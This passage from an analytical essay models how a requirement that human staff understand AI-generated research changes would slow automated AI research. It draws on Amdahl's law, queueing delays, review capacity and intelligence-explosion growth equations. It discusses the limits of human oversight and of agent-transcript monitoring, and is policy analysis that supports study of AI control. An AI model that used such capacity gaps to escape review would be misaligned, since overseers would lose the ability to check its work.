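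The result is direct evidence about how new reviewers develop. It is weaker evidence on whether an expert who stops writing code loses the ability to read it, since the participants were new to this library and used it only briefly. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, also warns against extending such findings to the whole population and argues that existing data cannot settle whether AI is eroding skills at that scale. Usage data record what people produce with AI but not what they could do alone, and controlled studies measure independent ability only in small groups and narrow settings.

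People may not notice when AI assistance adds to their mental load. In an experiment reported in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants read pieces of code with and without AI assistance and answered four questions about each. The assistance made no difference to their scores, but it slowed their reactions to a separate signal by 11.2%, a standard sign of heavier mental load. They did not report working any harder. This is a reason for some caution about surveys that ask engineers how well they understand AI-written code. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers by the publisher LeadDev, described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey.

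The evidence on skill at the leading AI companies is still anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers were losing both "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Whether researchers have lost the ability or only the will affects when a company would need to adopt a comprehension requirement. A rule can make people read again within a week, but restoring lost ability could take months or years. A company that waits might therefore be able to review less than today's rates suggest. Adopting a rule early would give people regular practice in following the work, which should slow the decline in their skill.

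### From product software to AI research

Reading speeds for other code probably apply fairly well to AI research, since a training recipe is also code and a reviewer still has to know the system around it. Line counts are a less reliable guide to how much people would have to review, because much research code is written for a single experiment and then goes unused. If people had to understand only the changes a company keeps, they would have far less to read than the growth in code suggests.

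However, each change the company keeps may take longer to understand. A reviewer of ordinary product code mainly works out what a program will do. In AI research, the reviewer also has to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, which can mean checking the data, the comparison and the scoring. Lines per hour does not measure that work. A reviewer might read the code for a comparison in ten minutes but need a day and another training run to find out that the comparison was unfair.

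A steady rate of undone changes would be even less reassuring in a research codebase than at the company with the doubling target. When a faulty change breaks a product, customers complain and engineers undo it, but a bug in an experiment may never show up in the results.

Public AI projects are closer to this work than business software is, but Bodkin and colleagues caution that these projects differ from private research in many ways, including people's reasons for hiding their use of AI. The doubling-target data also end in April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models. Better agents could write code that is easier to follow, or produce so much more of it that reviewers fall further behind.

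We can't tell from comment counts alone which of these is happening. Reviewers comment less when they stop paying attention, but also when an automated reviewer has already caught the small errors or the author has explained the change well. They comment more when they engage closely, but also when the code is confusing. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same authors and took 20% longer to get from first review to merging, but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as reviewers engaging more closely, but the results would look much the same if reviewers were struggling to work out what the code did.

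Bodkin and colleagues accept the limitation and use comment rates only to decide where to look more closely. To measure how much work its staff can actually understand, a company could take a random sample of recent research changes, give each to a qualified reviewer, and time how long the reviewer needs before they can explain it without help. None of the three studies measured how long that takes.

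## How one human step limits a fast research pipeline

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, as its staff pushed more code through the company, "human code review has become a new bottleneck". It called this a sign of Amdahl's law, which says that when only part of a job gets faster, the remaining parts limit the overall speedup. The law and some simple queueing theory show how much a comprehension requirement would slow a company at one moment, before better models feed back into the research. Round numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

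### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines that split a job among many processors. Suppose that a share h of the original work stays at human speed and that AI does the rest s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, this can never exceed 1/h.

Suppose a project used to need 100 hours of work, and people must still do 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster, that part takes 4.5 hours. The project now takes 14.5 hours, so it is 6.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 human hours, so the project can be at most 10 times faster. If people must do 25 of the 100 hours, it can be at most 4 times faster.

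People would do some of the work even without a comprehension requirement. Anthropic considers a future in which they mainly set the direction, which it puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. The cost of the rule is therefore the difference between two speed-ups. Suppose that people do 5% of the work without the rule, and either 10% or 25% with it:

| Share of work at human speed | AI twice as fast | AI 20 times as fast | Unlimited AI speed |
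|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no rule) | 1.9 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 10% (lighter rule) | 1.8 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 25% (stricter rule) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4 |

The lighter rule reduces speed by about 5% when AI is twice as fast as people, by a third when it is 20 times as fast, and by close to half when it is far faster still. A company could adopt such a rule today and hardly notice it, then find two years later that it slows research a great deal. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that each further step a company hands to AI speeds it up more than the previous one did, so keeping people in the remaining steps sacrifices more and more speed.

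Nobody has measured h for AI research. For ordinary software, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas estimated it from results by Demirer and colleagues. Three generations of coding tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 36%, 109% and 180%, but raised software releases by only 10%, 20% and 30%. All three pairs fit Amdahl's law if AI sped up roughly 35% of the work and people did the other 65% at their old pace, which would cap the total speed-up at about 1.5 times. Newer tools sped up the same third of the work further but did little for the rest. The estimate is rough because it attributes every delay between commit and release to people.

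The law also assumes that people can't do less of the human step, but the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic suggests that they can. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher when more of one can make up for less of the other. Kwa (2026) infers a value of at least 0.5 between coding and the rest of research. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 between AI-written code and human review, which is much closer to fixed proportions.

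Requiring human understanding would set the second figure to zero, because no amount of extra code can replace a missing explanation. Amdahl's law therefore describes how AI companies work now only crudely, but it would fit a company that strictly followed this requirement.

### Delay and capacity

Anthropic has also stated that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. By Amdahl's law, doubling Claude's speed would make such a session only 1.1 times faster. But a researcher can run several sessions at once and attend to each in turn. The researcher then always has work to do, even though each session waits a long time.

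Delay is how long one change waits before the company may use it. Comprehension capacity is the hours staff spend on review divided by the hours each change takes to understand. If 500 people each spend 20 hours a week on review and a change takes five hours to understand, they can understand 2,000 changes a week. Doubling the reviewers would double the capacity, but each change would still take five hours to understand.

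Human review slows research most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a team makes ten improvements, each building on the last, and each takes two days of work and one day of review. The series takes 30 days. If AI does the work 20 times faster, the series takes 11 days with review and one day without it. Hiring nine more reviewers wouldn't help, because only one change is ready to review at a time.

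Automation could increase review capacity as well as use it up. Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who no longer write code or run experiments by hand have more time for oversight, although they may use it to make models more capable instead. In the example, increasing review from 20 to 30 hours a week would raise capacity to 3,000 changes. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would provide one of the two numbers needed to calculate capacity.

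Mistakes that reviewers miss also reduce capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and later has to repair the errors it let through. The human time per change is the review time plus the repair time averaged over all changes. If reviews take five hours and one change in ten comes back for 20 hours of repair, each change takes seven hours on average, and capacity falls from 2,000 changes to about 1,430. If the team cuts reviews to three hours and a quarter of the changes then come back, the average rises to eight hours and capacity falls further, to 1,250.

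### Why waits soar near full load

A reviewer can be too slow even with some time to spare, because changes arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

review time / (1 − utilization)

where utilization is the share of the available review hours that the reviewer is busy. With a five-hour review, this gives:

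| Utilization | Average time to finish, in review hours | In weeks, at 20 review hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 100 | 5 |

Raising the reviewer's workload from 90% to 95% of capacity takes only about 6% more changes, but it doubles the delay. At 95%, the reviewer has one spare hour a week to catch up after a busy spell.

This formula assumes a particular spread of review times. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general one, in which the wait also grows with how much the times vary. Suppose nine changes in ten take two hours to review and the tenth takes 32. The average is still five hours, but at 90% utilization the average change spends about 100 review hours waiting and being reviewed, twice the figure in the table. If every change took exactly five hours to review, the total would be 27.5 hours. Research changes may well resemble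 the uneven case, since checking a few of them requires a new training run.

Sharing the work greatly shortens the queue. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses the standard formula for several reviewers who draw from one queue. By that formula, five interchangeable reviewers at 90% utilization would get the average change through in about 13 review hours, compared with 50 for a reviewer working alone. With 500 interchangeable reviewers, the average wait would be less than an hour even at 99% utilization. Real reviewers are not interchangeable, though. The longest queues would form wherever only one or two people understand a system, so a company under the rule would have good reason to teach more people how that system works.

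When changes arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog keeps growing. If agents submit 2,200 changes a week and the staff can understand 2,000, it grows by 200 a week, and after a year it amounts to more than five weeks of work. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, describes this in open-source software, where the project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests open. After a certain point, many pull requests can't be merged because the code around them has changed too much, so someone has to update them and a reviewer has to look again.

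Ronacher's remedy is to limit incoming work. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. A company under a comprehension requirement would similarly have to give its agents fewer projects or let them wait. The rule would then slow the research itself, because the company could adopt improvements only as fast as its staff could understand them.

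Reviewers can also shorten an overloaded queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is the rational response. As the queue grows, an hour spent on one draft delays more of the others, so reviewers let more drafts through unread and spend less time on the rest. This temptation grows as the agents get better at producing work. The formulas above therefore apply only if the company enforces the five hours.

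### Reviewing only what the company keeps

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses Amdahl's law alongside computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 response, which was that people with faster machines often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. In AI research, an agent can try a thousand versions of a training recipe where a person would have tried ten, but the reviewer still has only one recipe to understand.

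Requiring staff to understand only the changes a company adopts saves more work when a smaller share of experiments produces a change worth keeping. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over two days, or one in 35. The website Garry's List reported that the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments in a run on a larger system, or about one in ten. If a company adopts one experiment in ten and needs to understand only those, staff who can understand 2,000 changes a week can keep up with 20,000 experiments a week. At one in 35, they could keep up with 70,000.

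*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes a similar division of work. A person described what to improve in a short paragraph, an agent usually ran up to twenty rounds of experiments, and the person then judged whether the improvement was real. All eleven attempts produced an improvement within a working day. The person's judgment was the only indispensable human contribution, but it was needed far less often than once per experiment.

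The 500 reviewers in the example could not come close to reading everything that agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than four million hours a week, and the reviewers have 10,000.

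The amount of agent work behind each human decision is also growing quickly. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Pistillo and colleagues note that the figure was 5.7 by November. At that ratio, a researcher who spent half of every day on review would have four hours to deal with about 46 hours of agent work. This workload is manageable if most of the agent work goes into experiments that nobody adopts, but the ratio nearly doubled in about three months.

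Reviewing only adopted changes raises the limit on experiments but not on improvements. If agents chose experiments better and the company kept one in five instead of one in ten, the same reviewers could keep up with only 10,000 experiments a week, and the company would still adopt 2,000 changes. Better agents could therefore save a lot of computing power without increasing the number of changes adopted, although each change might be worth more.

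Reviewers can't ignore the discarded experiments completely, either. If an agent tried 700 useless changes and one in twenty looked good by luck, it would report 35 improvements, so a reviewer needs to know how many attempts came before a success to judge how far to trust it. Karpathy's 20 changes also sped up training of a larger model, which is good evidence that they were not all luck. Failed experiments can also count as research changes, since a failure may lead a team to give up on a good idea. If a rule covered such results, reviewers would have more to check than the adoption ratio suggests.

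Reviewing related changes together raises capacity further. Suppose four of the five hours go into learning how a system works and only one into the change itself. Twenty changes to the same data filter would take 100 hours to review separately but 24 hours together. But the first change in the group has to wait for the last, and if the group makes the model worse, somebody has to find out which change caused the problem. Grouping also saves no time when the changes have little in common.

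### Building on changes before anyone understands them

A company could avoid most of the delay by letting agents use a change provisionally before a reviewer approves it. If the reviewer rejects the change, the company removes it and everything that depends on it. In the series of ten improvements, the agents could finish in a day and the reviewers could complete their reviews over the next ten days.

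The risk rises with the number of unreviewed changes the work depends on. If reviewers reject 5% of changes, work that depends on ten of them has a 40% chance of losing at least one, and work that depends on twenty has a 64% chance. Agents can often redo the lost work quickly. But reviewers, who are scarcer than agents, have to check the new version, and the computing power used on the old version is wasted.

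*SARC* proposes comparing the expected wait for the human step with the time before an action becomes harder to undo. If the wait is longer, the human step comes too late. An engineer can remove a small code change within minutes on the day it goes in, but removing it two weeks later is more trouble. Once a large training run has used the change, even retraining the model won't remove code the model has already written for other projects. A mistaken result that led people to abandon a promising idea is even harder to undo.

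When the wait for review is too long, *SARC* recommends adding reviewers, sending them fewer cases, or blocking the action. In AI research, blocking could mean keeping unreviewed changes out of large training runs. Agents could then work ahead of the reviewers for weeks, and the reviewers would have a firm deadline.

Provisional use shortens delays but doesn't increase the number of changes people can understand. If 2,200 changes arrive each week and people can understand only 2,000, the backlog of provisional changes grows by 200 a week. A cap of 4,000 unreviewed changes, two weeks' worth of review, would be reached in 20 weeks. After that, the agents could add new changes only as fast as people reviewed old ones, as they would without provisional use. With no cap, the company would in practice have stopped following the rule.

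### When computing power runs out first

A company may lack the computing power to run enough experiments to keep its reviewers busy. Suppose its chips can run 15,000 experiments a week, one in ten produces a change that it adopts, and its reviewers can understand 2,000 changes a week. The reviewers then receive only 1,500. The rule delays individual changes but blocks none, and reviewers can shorten the delay by reading code while tests are still running. If the company doubles its computing power, 3,000 changes arrive each week and a third of them have to wait indefinitely. The same rule would begin to slow the research once the company ran more than 20,000 experiments a week.

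The leading companies appear to be short of computing power. OpenAI describes it as "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, and says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. Neither company has published figures showing which limit it would reach first. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly.

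In practice the two limits probably overlap, because researchers who can adopt fewer changes can still choose better experiments or run larger ones. Kwa uses a formula, credited to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labor to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a rule that halved effective labor would reduce the pace by about a third. The reduction is smaller if computing power matters more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labor would have to speed up about fivefold to double the pace of progress, and interprets another group's model as requiring about an eightfold speedup. With the same kind of formula, these figures imply that halving labor would reduce the pace by between a fifth and a quarter.

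Companies also tend to reassign computing power that a rule leaves idle. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A comprehension requirement that applied only to a company's most advanced models could similarly slow work on those models much more than the company's research as a whole.

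## The effect on an intelligence explosion

A comprehension requirement that slows research by a third at one moment can slow it far more over several years, because each delayed improvement would have helped produce the next one and the delays compound. Economists study this kind of feedback with an equation Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from this equation.

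### The growth equation

Applied to AI, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the software level, which measures how good a company's algorithms, data and training methods are. The left side of the equation is how fast A rises. R is research input, the amount of useful research work done at a given time, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more research each further percentage gain in A takes.

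Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional gain in software per year:

growth rate = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed human staff, R stays constant and the growth rate falls as A rises. Companies have avoided this so far by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

With full automation, better software would increase the amount of research that the same chips can do. If doubling the software level A doubles the research input R, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software level, and the growth rate rises over time. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving but more and more slowly.

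Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

The assumption that R rises in step with A is easiest to defend when A measures efficiency. Software that runs the same model on half the chips lets a company run twice as many copies of it. The assumption is harder to defend when the models get smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that under the standard equation, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could outdo one of the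 field's best researchers.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose results Chan and colleagues use, measured research input by counting the authors who published in each field. Their central estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it is 1.07 to 3.21.

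Tadepalli collects other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess from Erdil and colleagues (2024) and a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson (2025). His own estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). It relies mainly on the falling cost of running a model at a given level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can support. By his estimates, the efficiency of running models has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so r is only slightly above 1.

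When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across plausible ranges, an intelligence explosion followed in 49% of his simulations. He warns against taking this as a probability, because the data are too poor. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Historical estimates of r may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Tadepalli, retrained old model designs to see where past efficiency gains came from. Of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of about 2.6. Much of that progress might never have appeared without growing computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of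 Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest instead that researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected larger computers, and might have found other methods if computing power had stopped growing. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that, for this to happen, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that the company's staff reported were accurate, it would be only 9% per point, about 60% of the required gain.

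Cunningham and colleagues expect the percentage to rise as models improve, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. METR later found that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but this doesn't show whether the company has reached the threshold. A company can speed up a great deal by adding chips and staff without having a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress at first.

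### Computing power, parallel work and data

The dispute over computing power is about whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace computing power. It was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, so labor could easily replace computing power. But the estimate fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, which means extra labor would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

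The two results lead to opposite conclusions. In the first case, an explosion needs only r above 1. In the second, progress would have to accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their 27 yearly observations from four companies are too few to show which version is right. They also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

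Kwa's formula, a middle position, gives labor an exponent of 0.55. If computing power stays fixed, this multiplies r by 0.55, which lowers estimates from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.7–1.0. An explosion driven by software alone would then be unlikely even without a comprehension requirement, though the requirement would still slow research.

Even with plenty of chips, a company can't keep dividing research into more parallel pieces. In *Even after R&D is automated*, Trammell (2026) points out that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results. This limits how much research input a company can use at any moment. Better technology, such as tools that coordinate teams of agents, raises the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the research input, the standard result holds.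 If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises slowly enough, growth doesn't accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a similar argument about new architectures and theories, which it treats as the product of one insight after another. Using more agents would not speed up this work, but using faster ones would. An AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of that person's work in under four days.

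Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which works better for coding and AI research than for biology.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier critique of the AI 2027 forecast, argued that improving data is messy work that depends on browsing examples and building intuition. It predicted a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and METR's assessment now counts against that prediction. One of its examples is still relevant to a comprehension requirement. The Tülu 3 team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. Finding out why a gain like that happens could take much longer than confirming it, which takes one comparison.

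### Human approval in published models

The equations in the work by Chan, Tadepalli, Cunningham, and Whitfill and Wu include people only as workers who produce research, and have no term for human approval or understanding. Tadepalli describes the AI Futures Project's 2025 takeoff forecast as a model of the same Jones type, which measures research as a single quantity. His description mentions no approval step but is too brief to rule one out.

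The closest thing to an approval term is in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the share of the potential gain that makes it through testing, review and training into the next system. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if the expression combining these terms is above 1, and its effect dies away if the expression is below 1.

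Burtsev says human review is one of the bottlenecks that can lower χ as the volume of work rises. People can stay involved without lowering it much if they evaluate AI-made research efficiently. The paper's simulations assume that χ climbs from 0.5 toward 1 as AI improves, but it would tend to fall if a fixed staff had to understand all the research. For example, if a/σ is 3, the reproduction number is 1.5 when half of the potential gain gets through (χ = 0.5) and 0.75 when a quarter does. A review bottleneck could therefore end a self-sustaining acceleration even if the AI systems themselves didn't change. Nobody has measured χ, and Burtsev chose its values to illustrate different outcomes.

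Tadepalli's model also has a part that resembles a comprehension requirement. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labor, total research can't exceed a ceiling of

human research input / h^(1/(1−s))

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If h is 10% and s is zero, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value for s, 0.61, it is about 370 times. Strict enforcement would push s toward zero for the human step.

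In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible because h keeps shrinking. He estimates, from the growing length of the tasks AI systems can complete, that h shrinks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. A rule that permanently reserved a fixed share of tasks for people would stop the ceiling from rising and rule out an explosion, however efficient the AI became. A rule that only slowed automation would have much less effect. At his central estimates, it would have to cut the returns from automating more tasks by about 70% before it changed the long-run acceleration, because until then the slower growth in efficiency is the tighter limit.

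Policy proposals have a similar gap. Bodkin and colleagues note that existing plans for pacing AI research include caps on computing power and a required delay before a company uses a new model for research. None of these plans requires evidence that people understand the work before it can advance.

### Adding a comprehension requirement

The model below is an illustration, not a published result. It adds a comprehension requirement to the standard equation by limiting research input to what people can understand.

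Suppose AI systems could supply a research input of k·A, where k is a constant, but the company may use only as much as its staff can understand. Their comprehension capacity is

H = H₀ · A^γ

where H₀ is today's capacity. The exponent γ is the comprehension elasticity, the percentage rise in capacity when the software level rises by 1%. If γ is 1, capacity rises in step with the software. If γ is 0.5, capacity doubles each time the software level quadruples. If γ is 0, people can understand no more than they can today, however good the software gets.

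The research input that counts is the smaller of k·A and H. When H is smaller, putting it in place of R gives

growth rate = δ · H₀^λ · A^(λγ−β)

The growth rate rises over time only if λγ is larger than β. Dividing by λ gives the condition

γ > 1/r

Research can therefore keep accelerating under the rule only if comprehension capacity rises fast enough as the software improves. With γ = 0, the exponent is −β, so progress continues but keeps slowing, as it would with a fixed human staff in the original equation.

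The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2 and the threshold for γ is about 0.83. The growth rate starts at 1 a year, which would make software 2.7 times better in a year if it stayed constant. This is close to the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use for past software progress. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| γ | Rise in capacity when software improves fourfold | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
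|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as no rule) | 4 times | 8 months | 4 months | 5 years |
| 0.83 (threshold) | 3.2 times | 8 months | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 9 months | 2.6 years | 15 years |
| 0 | none | 10 months | 19 years | 62 years |

The rule makes little difference at first. The first doubling takes ten months with a fixed capacity and eight months without a rule, a gap that would be hard to detect in real data. The tenth doubling takes 19 years with a fixed capacity and four months without a rule. All four cases start at the same pace, so the table leaves out any immediate slowdown when a company adopts the rule.

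After ten years with γ = 0, the software would be 36 times better than at the start. Without the rule, the equation gives an infinite software level in the tenth year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because some physical or practical limit would come first. The useful result is that growth speeds up above the threshold and slows down below it.

### Larger gains from each change

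A company could get around a limit on the number of changes by making each one more valuable. People can understand some very valuable ideas quickly. Tadepalli mentions two early gains in AI research: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. A researcher can explain either in a few sentences. If future AI systems found more ideas like these, progress could be much faster with the same staff approving changes.

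In the model, a one-time increase in the gain from each change speeds up research but doesn't affect whether growth accelerates or slows. If each change that people understood became ten times as valuable and γ stayed at 0, ten doublings would take about 16 years instead of 62, but each doubling would still take longer than the last. To change that, the gain per change would have to keep rising with the software level. If the gain rose as the square root of A, this would have the same effect as raising γ from 0 to 0.5, and ten doublings would take 15 years.

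Whether this could happen depends on how unevenly value is spread among ideas. Suppose agents test many candidate changes and send people only the best one. If the gains follow an exponential distribution, in which very large gains are extremely rare, the best of 1,000 candidates is on average only 2.6 times as good as the best of ten. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, as in a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, the best of 1,000 is about ten times as good, because the gain per change rises as the square root of the number of candidates. If agents also tested more candidates in proportion to the software level, the result would be the same as γ = 0.5.

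AI systems may also become better at choosing what to try. Trammell notes that the AI Futures Project's model allows AI systems to develop better "research taste", and Tadepalli says that superhuman taste features prominently in the project's forecast. A system with excellent taste could propose one important change instead of the fifty minor ones today's agents propose. A comprehension requirement would then slow research much less, even if people read no faster.

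Larger changes may take longer to understand, though. A company that combined fifty small improvements into one contribution would have fewer items to review but about as much to understand. The slowdown depends on the gain per hour of reviewers' time, so if a change that is twice as valuable also takes twice as long to understand, the rule slows research just as much as before.

### More staff and more computing power

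The γ = 0 case also assumes that the company never hires more reviewers. If staff grew by 20% a year and each person's capacity stayed fixed, ten doublings would take about 19 years instead of 62, and the company would by then employ 30 times as many people. If staff continued to grow 2.4-fold a year, roughly the recent rate at leading companies, ten doublings would take about seven years. But that would require more than 300 times today's staff, all skilled enough to understand frontier research.

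Hiring could therefore offset the rule for the first few years, but not for long after that. In those years, a company's progress would depend on how fast it could add people, much as it did before the company automated its research. This is a reason to expect fast progress to continue for some time even under a strict requirement.

Computing power would also keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as useful each year. Together, these increase effective computing power 12- to 15-fold a year. Even if a rule stopped software progress completely, computing power would still grow four- to fivefold a year, which is more than half of the total growth in logarithmic terms. People who already understand a training run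 have little more to learn when it is scaled up.

Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop, if strong enough, can sustain an acceleration without any software progress. A comprehension requirement would weaken the loop only indirectly, by making the models improve more slowly. But the loop can also be limited by local opposition to data centers, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

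So a company could be well below the threshold for γ and still see its models improve quickly. The rule affects the fastest part of the feedback, in which software improves software within weeks, but leaves in place most of the slower part, in which each cycle takes years.

### When the rule begins to bind

If people can already understand more than agents produce, the rule changes nothing at first. Suppose a company's reviewers could handle four times as much research as they receive, and their capacity never grows. With the same values of λ and β, research would accelerate for about 16 months exactly as it would without the rule. The software level would then have quadrupled, the reviewers would be fully occupied, and growth would begin to slow. Ten doublings would take about 27 years, less than half as long as if the rule limited research from the first day.

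Early evidence from such a company would be misleading. A government that studied the company's first year might conclude that the rule had no drawbacks, or that it had no effect. Anthropic's report that human code review is already a bottleneck suggests that leading companies have less spare capacity for review than such a company, although Anthropic's reviewers don't have to meet a formal standard of understanding.

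The outcome also depends heavily on r, as the next table shows. The table varies r by changing β, and keeps λ at 0.6 and the initial growth rate at 1 a year.

| r | γ needed for acceleration | Ten doublings with no rule | With γ = 0.5 | With γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess) | none is enough | 11 years | 42 years | 206 years |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 0.93 | 6.1 years | 20 years | 85 years |
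| 1.2 (low end for AI fields) | 0.83 | 5.0 years | 15 years | 62 years |
| 1.9 (language models) | 0.53 | 3.0 years | 7.3 years | 25 years |

If r is 0.83, research slows down even without a rule, because AI systems can't do enough research to overcome its growing difficulty. If r is 1.9, the acceleration can continue even if comprehension capacity grows only about half as fast as the software level, in percentage terms. The rule is therefore least able to prevent an explosion when the feedback is strongest, which is also when people would most want the rule to work.

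The threshold depends only on r, but the times depend on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues' averages give an r of about 1.4 but a much larger β than the table uses. With those averages and γ = 0, ten doublings would take more than 1,000 years. Economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, so such a figure deserves little trust.

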